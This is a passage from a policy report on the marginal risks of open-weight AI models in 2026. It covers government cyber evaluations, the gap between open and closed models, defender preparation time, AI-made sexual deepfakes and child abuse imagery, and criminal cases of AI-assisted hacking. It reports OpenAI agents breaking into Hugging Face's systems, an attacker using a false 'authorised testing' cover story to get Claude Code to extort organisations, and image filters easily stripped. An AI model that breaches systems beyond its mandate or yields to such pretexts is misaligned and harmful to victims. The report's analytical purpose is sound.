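AISI based its July estimate on 70 short tasks and a smaller set of simulated networks. The tasks cover skills such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without seeing its source code. Eighteen suit a technical person with little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years of experience, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 kept up with the best closed models of four months earlier at all four levels of difficulty.

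On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, GLM-5.2 matched the progress of Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers simulated networks like this one weaker evidence because it has so few. Together, the two kinds of test gave a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

AISI warned that this did not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which had made unusually large advances in April. It also thought its tests slightly underestimated open models, because it had made no special effort to maximize their performance.

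The open models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.5, which cost $12.50. An attacker can spend the savings on more attempts, so a comparison that gives every model the same number of attempts may overstate how far open models trail in practice.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before its weights came out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models had done so in six and seven.

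K3 was also well behind at building exploits, scoring 32.2% against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The security firm Irregular had a similar impression from its own tests. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes K3 as more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions, but K3 solved nothing in the firm's hardest set.

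K3's single complete attack may matter more to a small business than its low average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it access. If its true success rate were one in ten, an attacker who tried ten times would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The assessment was preliminary, and K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run.

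*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) estimated the gap in October using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives scores of 160 for GLM-5.3, 157 for GPT-5.4 (March) and 162 for GPT-5.5 (April). The best closed models in October scored 171. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months is at the long end of AISI's range, but Epoch seems to have counted back from October. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August, and counting from then gives a gap of roughly four to five months. The two organisations' estimates are therefore closer than they first appear.

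### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

In December AISI compared K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that both models had the same tools and no internet connection. AISI tested Mythos 5 with its safeguards off and K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to customers.

| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
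|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: the model starts inside a small company's network | Completed 3 of 10 attempts; average step 20 of 23 | Completed 2 of 10; average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced: the model starts outside, with no password | Completed 1 of 10 | Completed none; best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy: no known way to break in | Completed none of 12 | Completed none of 12 |

These networks had better protection than The Last Ones. Every machine in Doing Life ran antivirus software, and AISI had disabled the weaker ways of logging in. In the advanced version the machines also had their security updates, and the only target visible from outside was a website that AISI had deliberately left vulnerable.

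K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need a jailbreak or an altered copy. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42. An attacker would also have to pay for failed runs. If those cost the same as successful ones, each success would cost an average of about $140 on the first network and $420 on the second, which is still very little.

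The difference between three successes and two is too small to be meaningful. With only ten attempts, K3.1 Pro's true success rate on the first network could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The failures on Zero Energy don't prove that a model can't break in, since one that succeeds one time in ten would still fail twelve times in a row 28% of the time. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on Zero Energy in every run they completed, so the best closed models were clearly well ahead of both models.

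As in the earlier tests, nobody was defending the networks, and setting off alarms did not count against the models. The networks also had no cloud services, which many real companies rely on. AISI did not test exploit building, the ability that Moonshot had tried to reduce in K3.1 Pro, so K3.1 Pro may still be weaker than Mythos 5 at building exploits.

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. A constant gap can still become more dangerous because open models keep improving. In July an open model stalled a third of the way through an attack on an unprotected network, and by November one could sometimes take over a network with basic protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed ones in 2027. If the gap stays between four and seven months, an open model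 that can defeat Zero Energy should appear in the first half of that year.

### What defenders can finish in a few months

AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed models. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called such periods "adaptation buffers" in 2025. The idea is that even if nobody can stop a dangerous ability from spreading, people can prepare after it first appears and before almost anyone can use it.

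To protect software from a flaw, someone has to find it, the software's maintainers have to confirm and repair it, and users have to install the new version. If finding a flaw takes one month, repairing it two, and installing the repair another two, a five-month gap between closed and open models is just long enough, provided that defenders start on the first day. If they get access to the closed model a month late, some computers would still be vulnerable when attackers get an equally good open one. A model that finds flaws twice as fast would save only two weeks, because the other steps would take as long as before.

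Anthropic applied this idea in Project Glasswing, which it launched with Mythos Preview in April 2026 to secure the world's most critical software. Epoch AI puts the project's size at more than $100 million. By late September, participants had found more than 10,000 flaws.

Repairs have gone much more slowly. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, published in Infosecurity Magazine in November 2026, reported on a critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Only about 4% of the total had been marked as fixed after some seven months, and at that pace fixing the rest would take 13 years.

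Thirteen years is surely too pessimistic. Maintainers may have repaired flaws that aren't yet marked as fixed in the ledger, and they may be fixing the most serious ones first. They also have AI to help them write repairs. Still, judging from the figures, finding flaws no longer seems to be the slow part, and a longer head start would probably help most if maintainers had more people to check and repair what the models find. Lambert expects the steep rise in reported flaws to continue for a long time before it levels off. Users also have to install repairs quickly, because an open model can turn a published repair into an exploit, as Ament and colleagues showed with Firefox.

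According to Epoch AI, sceptics of Glasswing had a different complaint, pointing out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. This is a reasonable argument against the most alarming predictions about closed models, but it is less informative about open ones because OpenAI kept control of GPT-5.5.

### Defenders with open models

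When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend them, according to The Next Web. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argued that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI called that overstated, because a ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its methods in a week, faster than a hospital can change its own.

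Delangue is right that a defence is easy to copy once it works, but someone at each organisation still has to install it, run it and act on its warnings. Hugging Face's business is AI models, so it could use one in an emergency more easily than most victims. Its experience is good evidence that open models can help skilled defenders, but much weaker evidence that they can help hospitals.

Security staff benefit from the privacy and permanence of open models as much as other users do, and lower prices help the volunteers who maintain much of the world's free software. Cisco has released Antares, a group of open-weight models built to look for flaws in code.

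Defenders may benefit from using the same model as their attackers. In Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, GLM-5.3 found the same unreported flaw in every attempt on the most recent versions. If models are generally this consistent, a company that searches its own code first will find many of the flaws that an attacker with the same model would have found. But the company has to start as soon as the model comes out, because attackers can start the same day, and it needs staff to fix what it finds.

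### Why biology may adapt more slowly

AISI's estimates cover only hacking, and the institute warns against applying them to other abilities. The gap in biology may be just as short. The Next Web cites SaferAI's finding that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks.

Many defences take longer, however. A software company can test a fix in hours or days and send it to every customer over the internet, but a new vaccine has to go through human trials, and factories then have to make enough doses for everyone who needs one. Gopal and colleagues noted that countermeasures against Covid-19 took more than a year, so a five-month gap would end before the work was half done.

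There is also no close biological equivalent of Glasswing. Programmers can fix a software flaw before anyone attacks, but there is no simple way to fix people's lack of immunity to a virus. Even studying that weakness may produce information that an attacker could use, whereas a software flaw loses most of its usefulness to attackers once everyone has installed the fix.

Some biological defences could be ready sooner. Companies that make DNA to order could check customers more strictly, and governments could stockpile protective equipment or improve disease monitoring. Researchers have warned about AI and biology for years, so much of this work could begin before a closed model reaches a dangerous level of ability, which would make the gap between closed and open models less important.

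### What one country can achieve alone

In June 2026, US export controls barred foreign nationals from using Mythos. Days later, on 16 June, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2, which anyone in the world could download.

Uren was premature in arguing in Lawfare ten days later that open models had made the debate over Mythos moot. Someone barred from using Mythos could not get the same abilities from GLM-5.2, which scored less than half as much as Mythos Preview on CAISI's test of exploit building. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which were already on public sale.

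The argument was much stronger by November, when K3.1 Pro was available to download and performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. A perfectly enforced order would therefore have kept that level of ability from foreign users for about five months. The delay might have been longer if the order had also slowed Chinese developers, for example by making distillation harder, but there is no good evidence that it slowed them.

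Five months could have been valuable if defenders had used Mythos throughout. But Anthropic responded to the order by withdrawing the models from everyone, so defenders lost access for part of the time the order was supposed to give them. Even if Anthropic had managed to exclude only foreign nationals, it would have shut out security staff in allied countries, who protect much of the same software.

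The effect of a ban on publishing weights would depend on which country imposed it. On Raschka's general index, the best Chinese open model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models in early December, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. If the United States alone banned open releases, the gap would stay at about three months because K3.1 Pro would still be available, whereas a ban by China alone would widen it to about six months. Before Amazon released Ergo, a Chinese ban would have widened the gap more, because earlier American open models were further behind.

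Neither government was close to such a ban. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing AI models' hacking ability covered certain closed models but reportedly not open ones. Xi Jinping has supported open weights while calling for human control over AI, and China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Each country also has a reason not to act first. An American ban would remove Ergo, leaving American companies that want a strong private model with a Chinese one. A Chinese ban would leave that market to Amazon.

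## Sexual deepfakes and child abuse images made with AI

People with no technical training have used open-weight models to make sexual images of others since 2022. They have not used these models for any other serious harm for as long or as widely. Some of the images are sexual deepfakes, which show a real person in a scene that never happened. Others depict the sexual abuse of children, often with the face or body of a real child. Many image generators run on an ordinary laptop, so beginners can use them without the hardware needed for the largest language models, which they often lack.

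### How the skill became unnecessary

Before open models, people made fake sexual images with photo-editing software, which took practice. Kapoor and colleagues also cite a 2020 case in which a bot on a messaging app had used a cruder kind of AI to produce more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) still calls the open image models of 2021 and 2022 a "significant step-change", because they made misuse possible for people without expertise. The developer of the best-known model had included a filter against sexual images, but users easily got round it. Pornography made with adapted versions soon spread online, some of it showing real people.

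Someone with a few photographs and a home computer can adapt a model to reproduce one person's face. They can share the result as a small file, and anyone who downloads it can make pictures of the same person without knowing how the file was made. Downloaders can do this on their own computers, where nobody else sees what they are doing.

Apps and websites then removed the need to install anything. "Nudify" apps turn an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Research cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that open models drove the growth of services for making sexual images without consent. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation with legal permission to search for child abuse images and have them removed. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes single applications that now do what used to take several tools.

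Skill still affects quality. Many of the images and videos that IWF analysts see come from people with powerful hardware and methods that can take months to master, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. Those people also make and share many of the tools that beginners use.

### Fourteen million downloads

*Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study by the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, measured how far such tools had spread by examining two large public model libraries, Hugging Face and a site that specialises in images. On the second site, it found 34,439 adapted models that their makers had labelled as depicting a celebrity. Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022.

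Only 2,804 users had uploaded the deepfake models, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One user had posted 975 models, while about half had posted just one. The makers used the word "celebrity" loosely, since one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers examined about 2,000 deepfake models from both sites more closely and found that 96% depicted women.

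Hawkins and colleagues generated no pictures, for ethical reasons, so they could not tell how many images people had made or how many were sexual. Makers had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and had given very few a more explicit tag. But the site prohibited sexual images of real people, so makers had a reason not to advertise that use. The study also left out models shared privately.

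New deepfake models became much more common in August 2024, when another company published a better open image generator. By December, 44% of the adapted versions of that generator on the specialist site depicted real people. Open image models had already been available for two years, yet the new release seems to have added to the harm. This is some evidence against a developer's claim that its own open model will make no difference because earlier ones exist.

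### Child abuse images

In 2025 the IWF identified 8,029 realistic AI-made images and videos of child sexual abuse, up from about 7,000 in 2024. The number of videos rose from 13 to 3,443, while the number of still images fell by about a third. Several open video models came out in 2025, and IWF analysts say that offenders started using them immediately. The IWF placed 65% of the AI videos in the most severe category in British law, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it assessed that year.

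The number of still images has since risen again. The IWF (2026) found more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the figures as 6,310 for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025.

These counts are a poor guide to the total, partly because they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Analysts also record an image as AI-made only if its source or the data attached to the file shows it, so the most convincing fakes may be counted as photographs. Even so, AI accounts for a small share of the known material, about 1% of the still images in 2025 according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

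Victims' reports suggest that the problem is growing. British children can ask the IWF to remove sexual images of themselves, and since 2025 they have been able to say whether they think an image is fake. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) records 397 such reports in 2025 and 420 in the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may reflect children getting used to the new option, and some of the fakes may not involve AI. The IWF also cites a study by UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL, in which at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries said that someone had turned their pictures into sexual deepfakes in the past year. Most of those cases are presumably never reported to the IWF.

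### Why this verdict differed

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for sexual images. They based this on incidents with real victims, which they lacked for their example about software flaws. Adapted models were also much easier for non-experts to use than photo-editing software. Companies could enforce limits on sexual content in closed image generators, but users could easily remove the same limits from open ones.

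The other difference was that flaw-finding models also help defenders, while an image generator gives the person in the picture no comparable protection. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was already too late to stop general image models from spreading, but they considered it feasible to crack down on versions tailored to making sexual images of people without their consent.

The one earlier study they judged complete was *Generative ML and CSAM*, which the Stanford Internet Observatory wrote in 2023 with the child-protection organisation Thorn. It found that less than 1% of the child abuse material on the forums it examined was photorealistic computer-generated imagery, but that most of the computer-generated material came from one family of open models. It also predicted that sexual images indistinguishable from photographs would soon be common. By 2026, IWF analysts found little wrong with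 the AI images they saw, apart from slight blurring.

### Grok and the difference a host makes

A hosted service caused a similar scandal in early 2026, when people used Grok, the free chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of adults and children. The IWF cites a *Guardian* report on a study that put the total at about 3 million images in 11 days, or roughly 190 a minute. "Sexualised" covers many pictures that are not illegal, so the figure can't be compared with the IWF's own counts. The case still shows that a closed model with poor safeguards can produce harmful images very quickly when a company offers it to a huge audience.

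Committed offenders mostly avoided Grok and other hosted tools, and open models remain their "tool of choice". On the dark-web forums that IWF analysts monitor, users warned one another that a company running a hosted tool might keep records that could identify them. Some forums banned members who tried to use such tools for abuse images. In January 2026 one offender did post 16 images supposedly made with Grok, three of which were illegal under British law, but the IWF could not verify where the images came from.

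| | Skill the user needs | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open model on a private computer | Some, and a lot for the most realistic results | Nobody | Nobody, once the user has a copy |
| App run by a third party | Almost none | The app's owner | The owner, or authorities that can reach the owner |
| Grok | Almost none | xAI | xAI, for every user at once |

For casual users, ease of access seems to matter more than openness. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate is unlikely to install and adapt a model, but might type a request into a chatbot. But for people who expect the police to look for them, an open model's privacy is worth some extra work.

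The forums also provide something that the trials of novices could not, which is evidence about how real offenders respond to monitoring. They avoid it. Because they have open models to turn to, however, monitoring on hosted services mostly changes which tool they use. If there were no open models, some would probably take the risk of using a hosted one and others would give up. This is about the clearest evidence there is that open weights can add to a harm even when closed models are capable of the same thing. (It comes from people who discuss their precautions on forums, and less careful offenders may behave differently.)

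xAI could restrict Grok for everyone as soon as it chose to, and at the reported rate each day's delay meant about 270,000 more images. Nudify apps may be the worst combination for beginners, since they are as easy to use as Grok but their owners are in the business of producing these images. In hacking, a service that offers a strong model without refusals to people with no skill is still mainly a worry about the future. For sexual images, such services already exist.

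### What has limited the harm

Developers can keep abuse images out of their training data. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 verified images of child abuse in a dataset used to train a popular open model (Hendrix, 2023, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*). Removing such images is right for the victims' sake, but it does not make a model safe. An image generator can combine what it learned from separate, lawful pictures, and users can train it further on whatever the developer left out. In December 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 adapted models on one forum, including some that reproduced the likenesses of known victims. Cleaning the data for a new model also does not affect copies of older ones.

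Hosting sites have had more visible success, at least where they enforce their rules. The specialist site in the Oxford study bans photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to make them. The site said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for child abuse images and was removing another five to ten models a month. Its rules on adults were weaker, covering the sample pictures on display but not clearly forbidding models of real people made without their consent. Deepfake models made up 18% of the models the researchers examined closely on this site, compared with 4% on Hugging Face, which did forbid them. The two sites attract different users, so the rules may explain only part of the difference.

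Determined offenders can still get models from dark web forums, such as the one with 202 models. But a beginner has to know that such a forum exists and be willing to join it. Removing a model from a public library may therefore prevent more casual misuse, even though it has a limited effect on committed offenders.

Payment companies can refuse to deal with sites that sell these images. This could hurt nudify apps and people who sell pictures openly, although one advertisement quoted by the IWF accepted only cryptocurrency. Blocking payments would probably have little effect on the people who make the models. On the site in the Oxford study, users had tipped the makers of celebrity models a total of about $1,500, roughly four cents per model. Creators on the dark-web forums mostly share their work for praise.

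Criminal law has led to arrests but has not stopped the growth. In February 2025, police from 19 countries identified 273 suspects in a group that distributed fully AI-generated abuse images, and arrested 25 people. Europol, the EU's police agency, said the lack of national laws on such images had made the case exceptionally difficult. Britain already bans the images however they are made, and in 2025 its government proposed making it a crime to create, possess or supply a model designed to produce them. In the United States, 45 states have laws against AI-made abuse images, but no federal law explicitly bans the models. One federal court has also found that the Constitution may protect private possession of the images.

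Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are children. After thousands of deepfakes spread through more than 200 South Korean schools, universities and other institutions in 2024, over 80% of those arrested were teenagers. South Korea then made it illegal even to possess or view sexual deepfakes. A teenager who thinks of a nudify app as a joke may not know the law, so taking the app away is likely to prevent more harm than a longer prison sentence.

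### How far the lesson extends

Sexual images are a poor guide to whether AI can make an untrained person capable of a biological attack. Anyone who can use an image generator can make them, so p1 in the earlier formula is close to 1 and the harm depends mainly on how many people try. Suppose one person in 10,000 would make a deepfake if it took a day of skilled work, and one in 500 would if it took a minute. Easy tools would then cause 20 times as much harm. A biological attack still requires materials and practical skill, and far fewer people want to attempt one.

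The way the tools spread is more likely to carry over to other kinds of misuse. A few skilled people removed the safeguards, adapted the models and gave the results to many more people who could not have done this themselves. The same thing has begun with language models such as GLM-5.3. Hacking is the most similar to image-making, because it is done on a computer and people already share attack programs. But unlike someone making an image, a hacker has to get past somebody's defences.

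Deepfakes also show how quickly evidence can appear when a harm is common. Less than two years after the first widely used open image model came out, Kapoor and colleagues had enough real cases to draw a conclusion, but by then the models were on too many computers for anyone to withdraw them.

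## Crime and violence in which AI was used

People with little technical skill have used AI to write ransomware and to take over hundreds of devices that protect company networks. In the best-documented cases, they used hosted commercial services. Open-weight models appear much more often in accounts of the attacks of autumn 2026, when good ones had become cheap, but nobody can tell how many criminals run private copies. It is also often unclear whether the attackers could have done the same without AI.

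### What Anthropic saw in 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a seller in Britain who had offered ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. Packages cost $400 to $1,200. The seller apparently depended on Claude to write the encryption and to hide the program from security software, and could not fix faults without it. Anthropic banned the account.

This is probably the clearest known case of AI letting an unskilled person write serious malware. But Anthropic judged the seller's skill from the account's activity, and a competent programmer who hands all the work to AI can look much like someone who can't do it. Anthropic reported no victims or sales figures. Criminals could already buy ransomware before AI could write it. In this case, someone who might have been a customer used AI to become a supplier, and that supplier's customers don't need to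 use AI themselves.

Anthropic also found North Koreans using Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at Western companies under false identities. North Korea used to train such workers for years at its best universities. The ones Anthropic observed seemed unable to write code or a professional email on their own, yet they passed interviews and satisfied their employers. About 80% of their use of Claude looked like routine work for those employers. AI replaced years of technical education for these workers, but they also had government support, which few beginners have.

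Another user had Claude Code break into networks and steal data, possibly from 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. The agent read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic did not say whether anyone paid. The attacker had given the agent a file of preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. This suggests some knowledge of how such attacks work, and the attacker seems to have gained speed and labour from AI more than skill.

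Some of the other users were clearly experts. One group, which behaved like Chinese state hackers, used Claude for nine months to attack targets in Vietnam, including telephone companies and government databases. Fraudsters used Claude for more routine work, such as sorting stolen data and running a shop for stolen payment cards.

The report also describes how Anthropic's automatic checks, in October 2024, banned two of four accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking campaign before those accounts had sent any requests. The hackers abandoned the other two. According to outside researchers, the campaign has since compromised more than 140 victims. Anthropic kept these hackers off its service but did not stop the campaign, so they either found another model or didn't need one.

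### Six hundred firewalls

Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) provides the best evidence of an attacker with limited skill working at large scale. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group got into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries. AWS rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker used at least two commercial AI services to plan the attacks and write the tools for them. In one case, the attacker gave one of these services a victim's complete network layout, with working passwords, and asked how to get further in.

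The attacker got through firewalls that had weak passwords and no second login check, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls themselves. Criminals were automating password guessing long before chatbots existed, so the figure of 600 may exaggerate what AI contributed. AI probably mattered more once the attacker was inside. At several organisations the attacker copied the whole password database and targeted the backups, which is a common step before locking a victim's files.

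The attacker mostly failed against anything harder. When a system had its security updates, or the AI's plan didn't fit what the attacker found, the attacker could not adapt and moved on to an easier victim. Similarly, almost everyone in RAND's trial with 2025 chatbots failed the harder attack chains.

By late 2026 attackers were leaving more of the decisions to AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike on an attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker chose the target and told an agent to find a way in, without suggesting where to look. The agent found and exploited a flaw in the organisation's systems within 90 minutes.

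Such basic instructions show that the attack needed little skill from its operator, but an expert in a hurry might also have typed them. The attacker also relied on a harness, the software that guides a model through a long task, and building it took skill. Loui said that older models with easily defeated safeguards worked well enough for many attackers, and Johnson cites the open-weight DeepSeek as an example of a model that a good harness can make dangerous.

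| Case | Attacker's skill | Model | What AI seems to have added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware seller in Britain | Low | Claude | The ability to write the product |
| North Korean remote workers | Low, with state backing | Claude | Nearly all the technical work |
| Extortion of possibly 17 or more organisations | Probably moderate | Claude | Speed and labour |
| More than 600 firewalls | Low to medium | At least two commercial services | Tools, scale and help inside networks |
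| Break-ins at 14 companies, described earlier | Low | Claude Code and Codex | Agents to help with the hacking |
| Healthcare organisation in Argentina | Unknown | Not public | Finding and exploiting the flaw |

No one has shown that any of these cases depended on open weights. They are evidence that safeguards on hosted services let a good deal of misuse through, which reduces the marginal risk of an equally capable open model. However, several of these attackers lost their accounts, and a provider could not have cut off someone running a private copy in this way.

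### The rise of autumn 2026

In June 2026, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. Security consultant Jason Baker added that much of the AI-made malware in circulation wasn't very good, and that criminals were not yet skilled enough with AI to do what they wanted. Saxe expected a black market to develop that year, with sellers offering access to strong open models much as they already sold malware and stolen passwords.

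Five months later, officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining programs designed for authorised security tests, which let an AI agent probe a network by itself, with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". This is good evidence that criminals now use open models in real attacks. However, the NCSC did not estimate how many attackers used each route. Open weights add little to the danger if most attackers could easily switch to a reseller, but they may account for much of the rise if resellers are expensive or unreliable.

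Some of the officials' comments in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) are more reassuring. They said the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave a typical attacker no new ability. They also said the agents were noisy enough on a network for defenders to notice them easily, at least for now, and that ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen.

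This is good news for an organisation with competent security staff, but it is less reassuring about low-skill actors, who may be using methods that are new to them even if the NCSC already knows them. The officials also wrote that the tools provided "an uplift in capability", since they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. A beginner with an agent can exploit weaknesses such as a forgotten password or a missing security update.

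On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) warned of largely automated attacks on infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean artificial intelligence because an executive order requires it.) The attackers used Artex and other programs to automate several stages of the attacks, from scouting a target to stealing its data.

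Skinner (2026) reports in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI identified no victims or culprits and announced no arrests. Skinner adds that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. According to an earlier FBI alert, both criminals and state-sponsored groups used Artex. The warnings are therefore strong evidence of automation, but they don't show how many of the attackers were unskilled.

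US officials attributed most of a series of government and Microsoft outages that autumn to technical faults rather than attacks. According to Johnson, the outages appear to be partly a side effect of organisations rushing to patch flaws that AI had found.

### What the breach and flaw counts mean

Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that companies notified Japan's privacy regulator of about 830 cases of unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October. Monthly totals had been below 200 in the spring. September's total was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026), so the daily average rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in early October.

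The fivefold jump in breach reports is too large to dismiss, but the number of attacks may have risen much less. Companies must report a breach within days of discovering it, even if the attack happened much earlier, so the count would also rise if bad news led them to check their systems. One attack on a shared supplier can also produce many reports. Jiji Press's *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November attack on one company, Plaid, that exposed data from about 2,200 others. If each of those had filed its own report, that attack alone would have produced more than the 2,094 reports the regulator received from April to mid-October.

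AI's role in these breaches is mostly inferred from their timing and from how good the tools have become. Nippon.com reports that AI is thought to have helped with many of them, but neither it nor Xinhua gives a count. The figures don't show whether the attackers were beginners or used open models.

The number of known software flaws also rose steeply. The October wave of critical flaws led Lambert to withdraw part of an earlier reassurance about open models. In November, Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000, more than twice that of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI and found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

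Because the total number of flaws doubled while the share exploited stayed at 1.4%, the number exploited also doubled. Attackers would have exploited about 1,400 flaws in ten and a half months of 2026, or over 130 a month, compared with fewer than 700 in all of 2025, or fewer than 60 a month. If attackers had been able to exploit only as many flaws as before, the share would have fallen to about 0.7%. The share for 2026 could still rise, because some of the year's flaws were only weeks old and attackers may exploit them later.

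This calculation seems to conflict with what the NCSC was saying at the start of November. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in discovered flaws. The two claims may rest on different counts. A flaw that attackers use once adds as much to VulnCheck's share as one they use against 10,000 companies, so the number of exploited flaws could double while the number of victims barely changed. The NCSC may also have been looking at the period just before the rise became obvious. Either way, defenders had about twice as many urgent repairs to make, and had to pick them out from twice as many flaws that no attacker ever used.

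### Violent attacks

On 1 January 2025, a US Army Special Forces soldier died in a truck packed with fireworks and fuel that exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Las Vegas police said the soldier had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given information already available on the internet and had warned against illegal activity. The soldier was experienced with weapons, and it is hard to identify anything in the attack that depended on a chatbot.

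In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the bomber and injured four people. An FBI affidavit later alleged that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives, and that another person had shipped the bomber a large quantity of an ingredient.

A company that runs a chatbot can notice a dangerous user, but this helps only if someone then acts. In February 2026, a person committed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. About eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account because of its violent content. The company had considered telling the police but decided that the account did not meet its threshold for doing so.

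Police will find chatbot records in more and more cases whether or not chatbots make violence easier. If 60% of young adults in a country use a chatbot, about 60% of its young attackers would too, even if chatbots had no effect on them. To show that AI made a difference, investigators would need to identify something the attacker could not have learned or done without it. Nobody has publicly shown this in the Las Vegas or Palm Springs cases.

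Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has yet tested these allegations, which combine two kinds of harm. A chatbot that explains how to carry out an attack lowers the skill required. One that encourages a user's delusions may create the intent to attack, which could make violence more common without making anyone more capable.

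No AI-assisted biological attack is publicly known. Biological attacks of any kind are so rare that this would be the most likely outcome even if AI had doubled the risk.

### What stays out of the record

Most of the detailed cases come from companies looking at their own services. Anthropic found the ransomware seller because the seller was using Claude. If the seller had used a private copy of an open-weight model, neither Anthropic nor the model's developer would have seen the activity. Investigators might still have found the malware on a victim's computer, but they would not have had the conversations showing that its author couldn't program.

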